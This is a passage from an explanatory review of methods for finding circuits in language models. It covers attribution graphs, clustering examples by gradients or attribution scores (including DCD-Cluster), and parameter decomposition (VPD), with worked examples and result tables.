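4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as connections, and repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

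The trace begins with the components that directly affect an output the researcher has chosen, such as the logit of the right name.

Integrated gradients start from the corrupted prompt in EAP-IG, but in ACC++ they start from a state in which every score is 0, so the head attends equally to all tokens. A signal that raises every token's score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged and gets a rank value of 0. ACC++ therefore still compares the token that received attention with the other tokens in the same prompt. This comparison follows from how attention works, so nobody has to design a second prompt.

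The threshold is τ = k/d, where d is now the number of tokens the head can attend to. Equal attention would give each token a weight of 1/d, and a weight must be k times that to count, so a lower k gives a larger circuit. Franco and colleagues set k to 2.5 for IOI, which makes τ about 0.17 when there are 15 tokens. They chose this value by plotting the attention weights and finding roughly where the many nearly equal weights end and the few large ones begin.

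The table compares the average size of an IOI circuit for one prompt with the number of connections found by ACC, an earlier version of the method.

| Model | Nodes | Connections | Connections with ACC | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 639 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 354 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87 | 215 | 7,086 | 31% |

Franco and colleagues tested whether a signal was interpretable by first collecting passages of ordinary text in which it was strongest. A language model wrote a short description from these passages, and a language-model judge then applied the description to a mixture of random passages and passages in which the signal was strong. The signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. This test is fairly lenient, since a vague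 description can pass it, but more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma-2-2B failed.

The signals affect the model's behaviour. Removing them changed performance on IOI substantially, and much more than removing random signals did. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal, so its circuits are incomplete.

### Attribution graphs

MLP blocks are hard to trace because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, deals with this by replacing the MLP blocks with a separate network called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs using features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The study's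 largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has 30 million features.

Replacing the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

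They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention weights at their values from the original run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP blocks' output. The replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly on that prompt, although the two models may still reach it through different steps.

The researcher next chooses a target token, such as the model's actual answer. The attribution graph shows how active features, input tokens and error terms contribute to it. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature s on a later feature t is simply

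contribution = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. The feature's whole activation takes the place of the difference between two prompts in EAP's score, so the implied comparison is with the same feature switched off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They use a completeness score to measure how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. In one example, their default threshold left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a looser threshold left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. They then label the features, mostly by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

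Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

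To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". To find the California features, they had to trace a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They drew the original graph without a contrast but needed one for this replacement.

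Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs give them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They judged this themselves and did not measure it formally. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason the graphs fail is that they hold attention patterns fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph for "B" leads back to a feature that is active after the label of the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determines which tokens the attention heads attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of interactions between features.

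The method can now be used on models other than Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for models with public weights, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers may not always need a transcoder, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons.

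### What people still choose

None of these methods starts from the model alone. The table lists what each one needs for a trace.

| Method | Prompt | Output to explain | Threshold | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Any text, and a position in it | The model's final state at that position | Minimum importance of a connection | None |
| CD-T | Prompts for a task | A metric such as the logit difference | Share of heads kept in each round | Averages over corrupted prompts, or zeros |
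| ACC++ | One prompt | A direction in the output, such as the right answer | Attention weight, set through k | None for the trace, but a language model to describe the signals |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt | A target token | How far to prune the graph | A trained transcoder, and people to label and group its features |

Information flow routes require the least input from people. A program could extract them at every position in a large body of text without anyone naming a task or a right answer. This would produce a long list of routes, but it wouldn't show which ones belong to the same behaviour.

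### Completeness and specificity

Tracing without a contrast can reveal mechanisms that researchers didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". Patching might have found this too, but only if someone had thought to change the rhyme in the first line and test every token position.

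Tracing without a contrast produces a graph full of parts that explain little about the behaviour in question. When the model adds two numbers, many of the active features indicate only that the prompt is about mathematics, and many others make the model more likely to output some number. The model needs these features to answer, but they don't explain how it arrives at a particular sum. Lindsey and colleagues call such circuits "boring". Ameisen and colleagues often leave them out of their simplified diagrams and deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining parts explain. A person removes these parts after the trace, whereas using a corrupted prompt with two different numbers would have removed most of them beforehand.

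Even a trace that returns every active contributor on one prompt can miss features that affect the answer by being inactive. Comparing prompts can reveal them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. On a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because these features are off, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be "key to many circuit analyses going forward".

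The choice of output can make a traced circuit somewhat more specific. Tracing the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", instead of the logit of "Mary" alone, leaves out whatever raises both names equally. But choosing "John" as the alternative requires knowing what makes the task difficult, and designing a corrupted prompt takes much the same knowledge.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest the more systematic approach of tracing a family of related prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. For addition, this would remove the features that detect mathematics and keep those that depend on the particular numbers. It would not require corrupted prompts or a person to judge which features are boring, but someone would still have to choose the prompts in the family.

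## Can the model's own computation decide which examples belong together?

Clustering could replace human judgment about which prompts form a family. A researcher measures how the model processes each example, groups examples with similar measurements, and looks for a circuit in each group, without having to label the examples by task. In the main test of this approach, no group mixed prompts from two tasks, and some groups reflected finer distinctions that affect the model's circuits. But people still supplied the prompts, a corrupted version of each one and, in many of the tests, the number of groups.

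### Clustering predictions by their gradients

The approach began with *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, in which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that larger models perform better because they have room to learn more discrete skills, which they call quanta. They then looked for a small model's skills by clustering its next-token predictions.

They measured each prediction by the gradient of its loss. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should be large on the same weights. The algorithm has three steps:

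1. Compute the gradient for each prediction and scale it to a length of 1.
2. Find the cosine c of the angle between each pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links of different strengths and divides the examples where the links are weak.

Suppose a model had only three weights, and three predictions had the gradients (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The first two have a cosine of 0.96 and a similarity of 0.91. The third has a cosine of 0 and a similarity of 0.5 with each of them, so the algorithm would group the first two and keep the third separate.

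Michaud and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 predictions by Pythia-70M, a small open model. They used only predictions with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%, because a model that gets a token wrong may have no mechanism for predicting it. They also left out tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the same text. Such tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them in early runs. This trouble is a warning sign because copying by induction heads is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models.

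With 400 clusters, many but not all were coherent. Most of them contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. One more abstract cluster contained predictions of the next item in a numbered sequence, so the predicted tokens differed. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of the comma after opening phrases such as "A few moments later".

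These are judgements from reading the clusters. A shared token is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the gradient depends on the answer as well as on how the model reached it. Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on a small network they had trained on 500 known subtasks. Gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, but cluster sizes did not match how common the subtasks were. Michaud and colleagues call the method "neither very principled nor scalable".

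### Circuits for thousands of clusters

A cluster of predictions shows what a model can do but not how. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also found a circuit for each cluster. They used the same model and increased the number of predictions to 100,000. Spectral clustering was impractical at that size, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and used k-means. This method places k centres among the examples, then repeatedly assigns each example to its nearest centre and adjusts the centres until they stop moving.

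Marks and colleagues built their circuits from sparse autoencoder features and the connections between them. The examples in a cluster come from ordinary text and have no corrupted versions, so the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. They measured this effect by the loss on the next token in the text, so nobody had to name a right answer. They published thousands of these circuits, mostly without labels.

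They examined two clusters closely, and each turned out to contain more than one mechanism:

- Cluster 382 continues sequences such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Some features respond to many different numbers and letters and promote the next one. Others recognise only a particular repeated item, such as a "3" that followed the same word before, and help to turn it into "4".
- Cluster 475 predicts "to" before a verb. One mechanism handles sentences such as "They were excited to", where "to" directly follows a word that can take it. Another handles "They asked us to", where an object comes in between.

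The second cluster is the clearer failure, because its two mechanisms apply to different sentences and a finer grouping could have separated them. In the first, both kinds of feature can contribute to the same prediction, so no grouping of the examples would separate them. In both cases, the gradients were similar enough to form one cluster, and only the circuit revealed the difference. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such clusters as an open problem.

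*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) reused cluster 382, which an algorithm had produced, as a dataset but changed the metric. A person chose the new metric, the activation of a single attention feature in layer 3, and the search was for whatever makes that feature more active.

### DCD-Cluster

Rai and colleagues group examples by the connections they rely on. Their framework is called data-driven circuit discovery, or DCD, and the version that uses clustering is DCD-Cluster. It works as follows:

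1. Run EAP-IG, the attribution method used in their transfer tests, on each example separately. This gives a vector with one score per connection, or about a million scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
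4. Group the examples with k-means.
5. Run EAP-IG again on each group to find its circuit.

If an example has scores of 60, −30, 9.5 and 0.5 on four connections, the first three make up 99.5% of the total absolute value, and the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). An example with scores a tenth as large gets the same vector. The second step therefore compares which connections the examples use and ignores how strongly they use them.

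The first test mixed prompts from different tasks, about 1,000 in total for each model. Llama's mixture had 13 variants of four tasks, while GPT-2 small was given only IOI and sequence completion because it does badly on the other two. A statistical rule set the number of clusters at seven for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and eleven for Llama. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from a single task. Each cluster's circuit was faithful on examples of its own task, but its faithfulness was close to 0 on the others. Some clusters contained only one variant of a task. In GPT-2 small, for example, IOI prompts with two people, three people and letters fell into different clusters.

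Rai and colleagues then mixed variants of a single task, using the seven pairs from their 136-pair transfer test in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs. In four pairs, the circuits' faithfulness also followed a clear pattern, with different circuits suited to different variants.

### Comparison with random splits

As a control, Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random into groups that matched DCD-Cluster's in number and size, and found a circuit for each group. On pairs of variants whose circuits had transferred, DCD-Cluster did no better than these random splits. This is expected if the variants share a mechanism, because any sample of the prompts would then lead to much the same circuit. But it means the evidence for the method comes only from the pairs whose circuits did not transfer, and mainly from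 the four with a clear pattern.

The control also shows why a high overall score means little here. Rai and colleagues score a set of circuits by using, for each test prompt, whichever circuit is most faithful on it. Suppose two circuits each score 0.9 on an independently chosen random half of the prompts and 0.6 on the rest. Each averages 0.75, but taking the better score on each prompt gives an average of 0.825, even though neither circuit specialises in any kind of prompt. The measure also gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model than to circuits that match it. The May 2026 version of the paper presented high scores on this measure as evidence that DCD finds more faithful circuits, although random splits often scored about as well. The latest version makes a weaker claim and uses the measure only to check that the circuits together cover the test prompts.

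Putting two variants in separate clusters does not show that they use different mechanisms. The table compares the clusters with the results of the transfer test.

| Variants | Model | Did the clusters separate them? | Did the circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names or with letters | All three | Exactly | Neither way |
| IOI with the right name first or second | GPT-2 small | Mostly | One way |
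| Entity binding with commas or full stops between items | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | One way |
| Addition of two or three numbers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Exactly | Both ways |
| Sequence completion with the shortest or a longer pattern | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Almost exactly | Both ways |

The two addition circuits are interchangeable, each with a faithfulness of 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The clusters still separate the two kinds of sum perfectly, so the attribution scores must differ in some consistent way that has little effect on how well the circuits work. An extra number in the prompt could change which connections have small scores without changing how the model adds.

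The row for commas and full stops has the opposite pattern. Each cluster contains equal numbers of both variants, which suggests that the model treats them alike, yet the circuit found with full stops fails on the prompts with commas. That circuit has a faithfulness of 0.45 even on its own prompts, while the circuit found with commas reaches 1.07 on those same full-stop prompts. The one-way failure therefore probably reflects a poor circuit. Clusters and transfer tests can each reveal errors in the other, and a claim that the model uses different mechanisms for two groups of examples is much stronger when both support it.

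Franco and colleagues' traces of GPT-2 small, which use no corrupted prompts, also split by name order. In Qwen and Llama, however, DCD-Cluster puts the two orders in the same cluster. Nobody specified name order as a distinction in either method, so the split in GPT-2 small probably comes from the model itself.

### Human choices behind the clusters

The mixtures contained only prompts that Rai and colleagues had generated from templates for four tasks, in roughly equal numbers per variant. Clustering can only divide the prompts it is given, so if the mechanism behind IOI is also used for a very different kind of sentence, no cluster will reveal this unless someone includes such sentences.

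The corrupted prompts are a more serious problem, because they bring the task label back in. To produce them for EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each task:

- In IOI, a random name replaces the second "John".
- In entity binding, the question asks about a box that is not in the list.
- In addition, another sum replaces the original.
- In sequence completion, new tokens break up the repeated pattern.

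The wrong answers that define the metric also depend on the task. Two IOI prompts may therefore have similar attribution scores partly because the same rule produced their corrupted versions, which could explain some of the clean separation between tasks.

The same doubt applies within IOI. Prompts with three people formed their own cluster in all three models, but they are also the only IOI prompts in which the corruption changes two names instead of one, so the corruption may explain the cluster. The random splits can't rule this out because they use the same corrupted prompts. A more informative check would be to recompute the scores with one rule for every prompt, such as setting values to zero, and see whether the clusters remain.

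EAP-IG also needs an output to explain. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) avoids specifying one by letting the model write many continuations of a prompt. It then clusters the continuations by meaning and by how the model's computation on the prompt contributed to them. This reveals groups that either measurement alone would miss, and steering experiments suggest that the groups correspond to something in the model that affects its output. But the method measures meaning with a semantic embedding, a vector that represents what a text is about. Such vectors normally come from models trained on human writing, so human concepts influence which continuations count as similar.

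The number of clusters is another choice. For the mixtures of several tasks, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with how compact they would be if the points were scattered at random. On the GPT-2 small mixture, it gave 6 to 12 clusters, depending on the clustering algorithm. On mixtures of two or three variants of one task, it gave a median of 10. For these mixtures, they therefore set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which they call an oracle choice because that number would be unknown in a real application.

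This choice affects the conclusions. Llama's circuit for the first box in a list of eight does not transfer to the last box, or the reverse. Questions about these two boxes shared a cluster in the mixture of four tasks, where the rule gave eleven clusters. They fell into separate clusters in a mixture of box positions alone, with the number of clusters set to eight. A researcher who saw only the four-task result would have concluded that the model handles the two questions in the same way.

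The last human step is naming the clusters. Rai and colleagues could do this easily by checking which variant each prompt came from, but known labels do not always help. When Franco and colleagues clustered IOI traces from Gemma-2-2B, the groups seemed to depend on finer details of the prompts and did not match the order of the names or the wording. The algorithm can find a circuit for such a group without a name, but people need one to know when the circuit applies. Rai and colleagues leave open how to describe such clusters and how to assign new examples to them.

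### Clustering unselected text

If DCD-Cluster were run on ordinary text, people would no longer have to choose the tasks, but the attribution scores would have to be computed differently. The loss on the next token could replace the comparison between right and wrong answers, and zero or average activations could replace those from corrupted prompts, much as in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. As in other searches without a contrast, the circuits would then include general components. These should harm the clusters less than the circuits, because connections that all examples share don't help to tell the examples apart.

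The closest existing work groups unselected text but does not look for circuits. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, took 780,000 tokens with their contexts from 13 collections of text, including computer code, legal documents and web pages. They used Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights. For each token y in context x and each attention head C, they computed the susceptibility

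χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ],

where w is a version of the weights, φ(w) is a quantity measured for head C, ℓ(w) is the loss on y, and L(w) is the average loss over all text. The covariance shows whether changes in the head go together with changes in how well the model predicts this particular token. Each token then has a list of susceptibilities, one per head, and tokens with similar lists are neighbours. The clustering algorithm looks for sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to the rest.

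The clustering method found 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues could interpret, without anyone setting that number beforehand. One contains words that start a sentence, another the exponent 2 in formulas, and another the commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the clusters aren't an accident of one method or one small model, but it doesn't establish that each cluster has its own circuit. The clusters also partly reflect patterns in the text, because tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons tend to produce similar responses.

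The amount of text matters because some mechanisms are rare. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, the share of predictions that use the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.083. The thousandth most common skill would account for about one prediction in 22,000. A sample of 10,000 predictions would probably contain no example of it, while 780,000 would contain about 35. The exponent is uncertain, but a method that needs dozens of examples per cluster will miss rarer mechanisms unless it covers a lot of text.

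Without known variants, researchers would also need another way to choose the number of clusters and check the result, and the transfer test could do both. An algorithm could keep splitting a cluster as long as each half's circuit does worse on the other half's held-out examples than it would if the split were random. It would keep Llama's two kinds of addition together, since their circuits are interchangeable, but separate IOI prompts with names from those with letters. Nobody has yet reported running such a procedure on unselected text.

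Even with a perfect rule for dividing clusters, all these methods would still put each prediction in a single group, as if it depended on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues call that assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. A sentence that requires both addition and a choice between two names would have to go into the cluster for one of those skills or into a new cluster for the combination. Decomposing the model's weights instead of grouping its examples would avoid this problem, because a single prediction could then use several parts.

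## Can a network be split into mechanisms with no task at all?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. It starts from the trained model and a large sample of text, so researchers don't have to supply a behaviour to study, a corrupted prompt or a right answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to every layer of a small language model. The decomposition captures much, but far from all, of what the model does. But to explain how the model predicts a particular word, they chose prompts, as other circuit researchers do.

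### Weights as a sum of parts

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Parameter decomposition rewrites such a matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how strongly its input points in the direction V and outputs U scaled by that amount. If V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) has a dot product of 3 with V, so the output is 3U, or (0, 6). The remainder Δ is whatever the parts don't capture. A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, because networks can represent more things than they have dimensions.

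Every matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for one with four properties:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the other parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The removal rule is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a circuit without them would pass the usual test. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both are necessary under the stricter rule.

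The stricter rule also excludes sets of parts that amount to a lookup table. Without it, someone could invent a separate part for every text in the dataset, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare that the model needs it only there. The model would then need just one part at a time, but the parts would have no relation to how the model works. Under the stricter rule, switching on the parts for other texts would ruin the output. For the same reason, if one set of parts reproduces the output on one text and a second set does so on another, the two sets together should work on both.

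### From APD to VPD

Largely the same team developed the method in three versions. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025), every part was as large as the whole model, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025) introduced rank-one parts, each within a single matrix, and tested them by removing random combinations. The team used both versions mainly on toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial problems. Other researchers used SPD to recover induction heads in a toy transformer.

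Removing parts at random was too weak a test on language models, because a part could seem unnecessary under thousands of random combinations of removals and still matter a great deal under a more damaging one. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026) therefore searches for the most damaging combinations during training.

To decide which parts the model needs, VPD trains a second network alongside them. This network receives the model's internal values on a text and predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every part at every token position. The method then multiplies each part by a mask:

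m = g + (1 − g) · r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the part stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the part may stay, disappear or be only partly active. Training adjusts the parts and the importances until the model's predictions hardly change, whatever the values of r. By its stated dimensions, the second network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model under study.

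### The five loss terms

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = 0.5 · L(adversarial) + 0.5 · L(stochastic) + 0.0002 · L(importance) + 0.0001 · L(frequency) + 10⁷ · L(Δ)

The adversarial and stochastic terms both measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with masked weights. The stochastic term uses random values of r, while the adversarial term uses values that an optimiser adjusts step by step to increase the divergence as much as it can.

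The importance term keeps the number of needed parts low:

L(importance) = average over positions of Σ gᵖ, summed over all parts.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which raises the penalty on small importances. An importance of 0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0001 when p is 2, but 0.16 when p is 0.4.

The frequency term discourages parts that do several jobs:

L(frequency) = average over positions of Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + n), summed over all parts,

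where n is the part's total gᵖ over the batch, or roughly the number of positions at which the model needs it. Suppose the model needs a part at 8 positions, each time with an importance of 1. Before averaging, the part costs 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4. If it combines two mechanisms that the model uses at 4 positions each, splitting it in two lowers the cost to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6. The importance term alone would give no reason to split, since the total importance is 8 either way. If the model needs both halves at all 8 positions, splitting doubles the cost, so they stay together.

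The last term, L(Δ), is the average squared entry of the remainder Δ. It pushes the parts to add up to the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversarial search. Parts that the model isn't using still add a little noise to its internal values, and most of this noise cancels out. An unlimited search could keep every part whose noise pushes one way and remove every part whose noise pushes the other way. To prevent this, they use the same r for all texts in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. The search then finds faults that affect many texts instead of noise in one.

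### A four-layer language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on text from the Pile, a large collection of English prose, web pages and code. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, which is all of them except those that convert tokens to numbers and back. Of the 38,912 parts available, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above a tiny cut-off. The model needed an average of 205 live parts at each token position, or about 2% of them.

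The table compares the model's loss on new text when it runs on different selections of parts, always without the remainder Δ.

| Active parts | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each part in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
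| Parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss. Loss falls steeply early in training and slowly afterwards, so small differences near the end represent a lot of computation. A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the right token typically receives about 20% less probability, but the original model had reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found in the literature was 10%, from replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

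The table also shows that the importances are imperfect. Adding the remaining parts at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84. The loss wouldn't change if the model didn't need these parts, so they contribute somewhat to the prediction.

Given enough steps, the adversarial search finds combinations of supposedly unneeded parts that make the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8.

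Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition should be. They suggest that it should withstand the removals someone might realistically want to make. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it makes the boundary between needed and unneeded parts depend on what people plan to do with them.

Many of the parts still have recognisable roles. In the second attention layer, one part responds to forms of "to be" and another to the word "it", and together they direct attention from "is" back to an earlier "it". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens, and the model needs its two parts at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. The pair for "it" acts mainly in one attention head, but the pair for recent tokens acts across several, so a method that treats each head as a unit would split up that mechanism.

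People also don't have to set the number of parts in advance, unlike the number of clusters in DCD-Cluster. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count uses a different definition of "live", so it doesn't match the 9,972.)

Although the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves matched only loosely between decompositions of the same model from different random starting points. The cosine similarity between each part and its closest match averaged 0.28, compared with 1 for identical parts and 0.01 for untrained ones. Some variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several rank-one parts can be divided among them in many ways. However, grouping the parts into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have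 many equally valid decompositions, in which case VPD finds only one of them.

### Back to chosen prompts

Even a simple prompt usually involves hundreds of parts. To make the analysis manageable, Bushnaq and colleagues picked a behaviour and discarded the parts that didn't contribute to it. In one prompt, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the parts fixed and trained new importances for this prompt alone. The new objective penalised high importances and replaced the comparison of all predictions with −log P("her") at that one position. The analysis therefore relied on a person to choose the prompt, the position and the right answer, but it still didn't use a corrupted prompt.

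This left 150 parts, with two main routes to "her". The first uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The second responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. Removing one attention part on the first route from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

They also tried a weaker version of the pruning that always removed the parts outside the graph. Only six parts remained, and they formed much the same two routes. On their own, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. But a brief adversarial search over the discarded parts brought it below 0.0005. The same kind of search lowered the 150-part graph's probability only to 0.443.

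Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small graph is unfaithful, and that the same problem probably affects most methods that find circuits by masking, which would include Edge Pruning. The criticism is fair if a circuit is supposed to contain everything that affects the prediction. But an adversarial search puts the model in states it would never enter by itself, so the collapse doesn't show that the six parts are the wrong ones. They are enough to produce "her" when nothing competes with them, and many of the other 144 presumably suppress competing predictions. The larger graph is more complete but much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it.

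To see how far the graph depended on the wording, they repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". The new graph had 160 parts, including 95 of the original 150 at the same token positions. The parts that carried femaleness were gone, but the route from "lost" remained. When they ran the princess prompt with only the six main parts from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is its default. Like a contrast in activation patching, this comparison separates what is specific to gender from what the two sentences share, and it also required a person to choose the change from "princess" to "prince".

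People still have to choose how heavily to penalize importances, and this choice, like that of a threshold, affects the size of the graph. The penalty was almost twice as heavy for the princess prompt as for the prince prompt (0.09 against 0.05), so the sizes of the two graphs are not directly comparable.

The other main example was the string "< u , v >", in which the model has to close the angled bracket. The pruned graph had 158 parts, most of which seemed to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. Removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. These two parts seem to determine which kind of bracket to close, while others register that one is open.

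A person or another language model also has to work out what each part does. Bushnaq and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write short labels for 10,000 parts, based on examples of text on which those parts mattered. They note that some labels missed details. Even with good labels, the graphs show only how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, which isn't enough to compute the model's output.

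### Decomposing only the parts that chosen inputs use

The full decomposition takes a lot of computation, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) save computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs.

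Their method trains on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. The parts must reproduce the model's predictions on the chosen inputs without relying on the remainder Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully active and can do whatever the parts don't. The penalty on importances applies to both streams, so mechanisms that matter only for ordinary text end up in Δ, which the method doesn't split.

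In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, one for each input, the method found exactly the three that handled three chosen inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied it to the same four-layer language model, choosing text written in CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638 parts, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these parts alone behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language they tested.

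The method can also support precise edits. In a larger, 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". They swapped the write directions of a few parts, which made the model complete each prompt with the other's answer but hardly changed its predictions on most other text.

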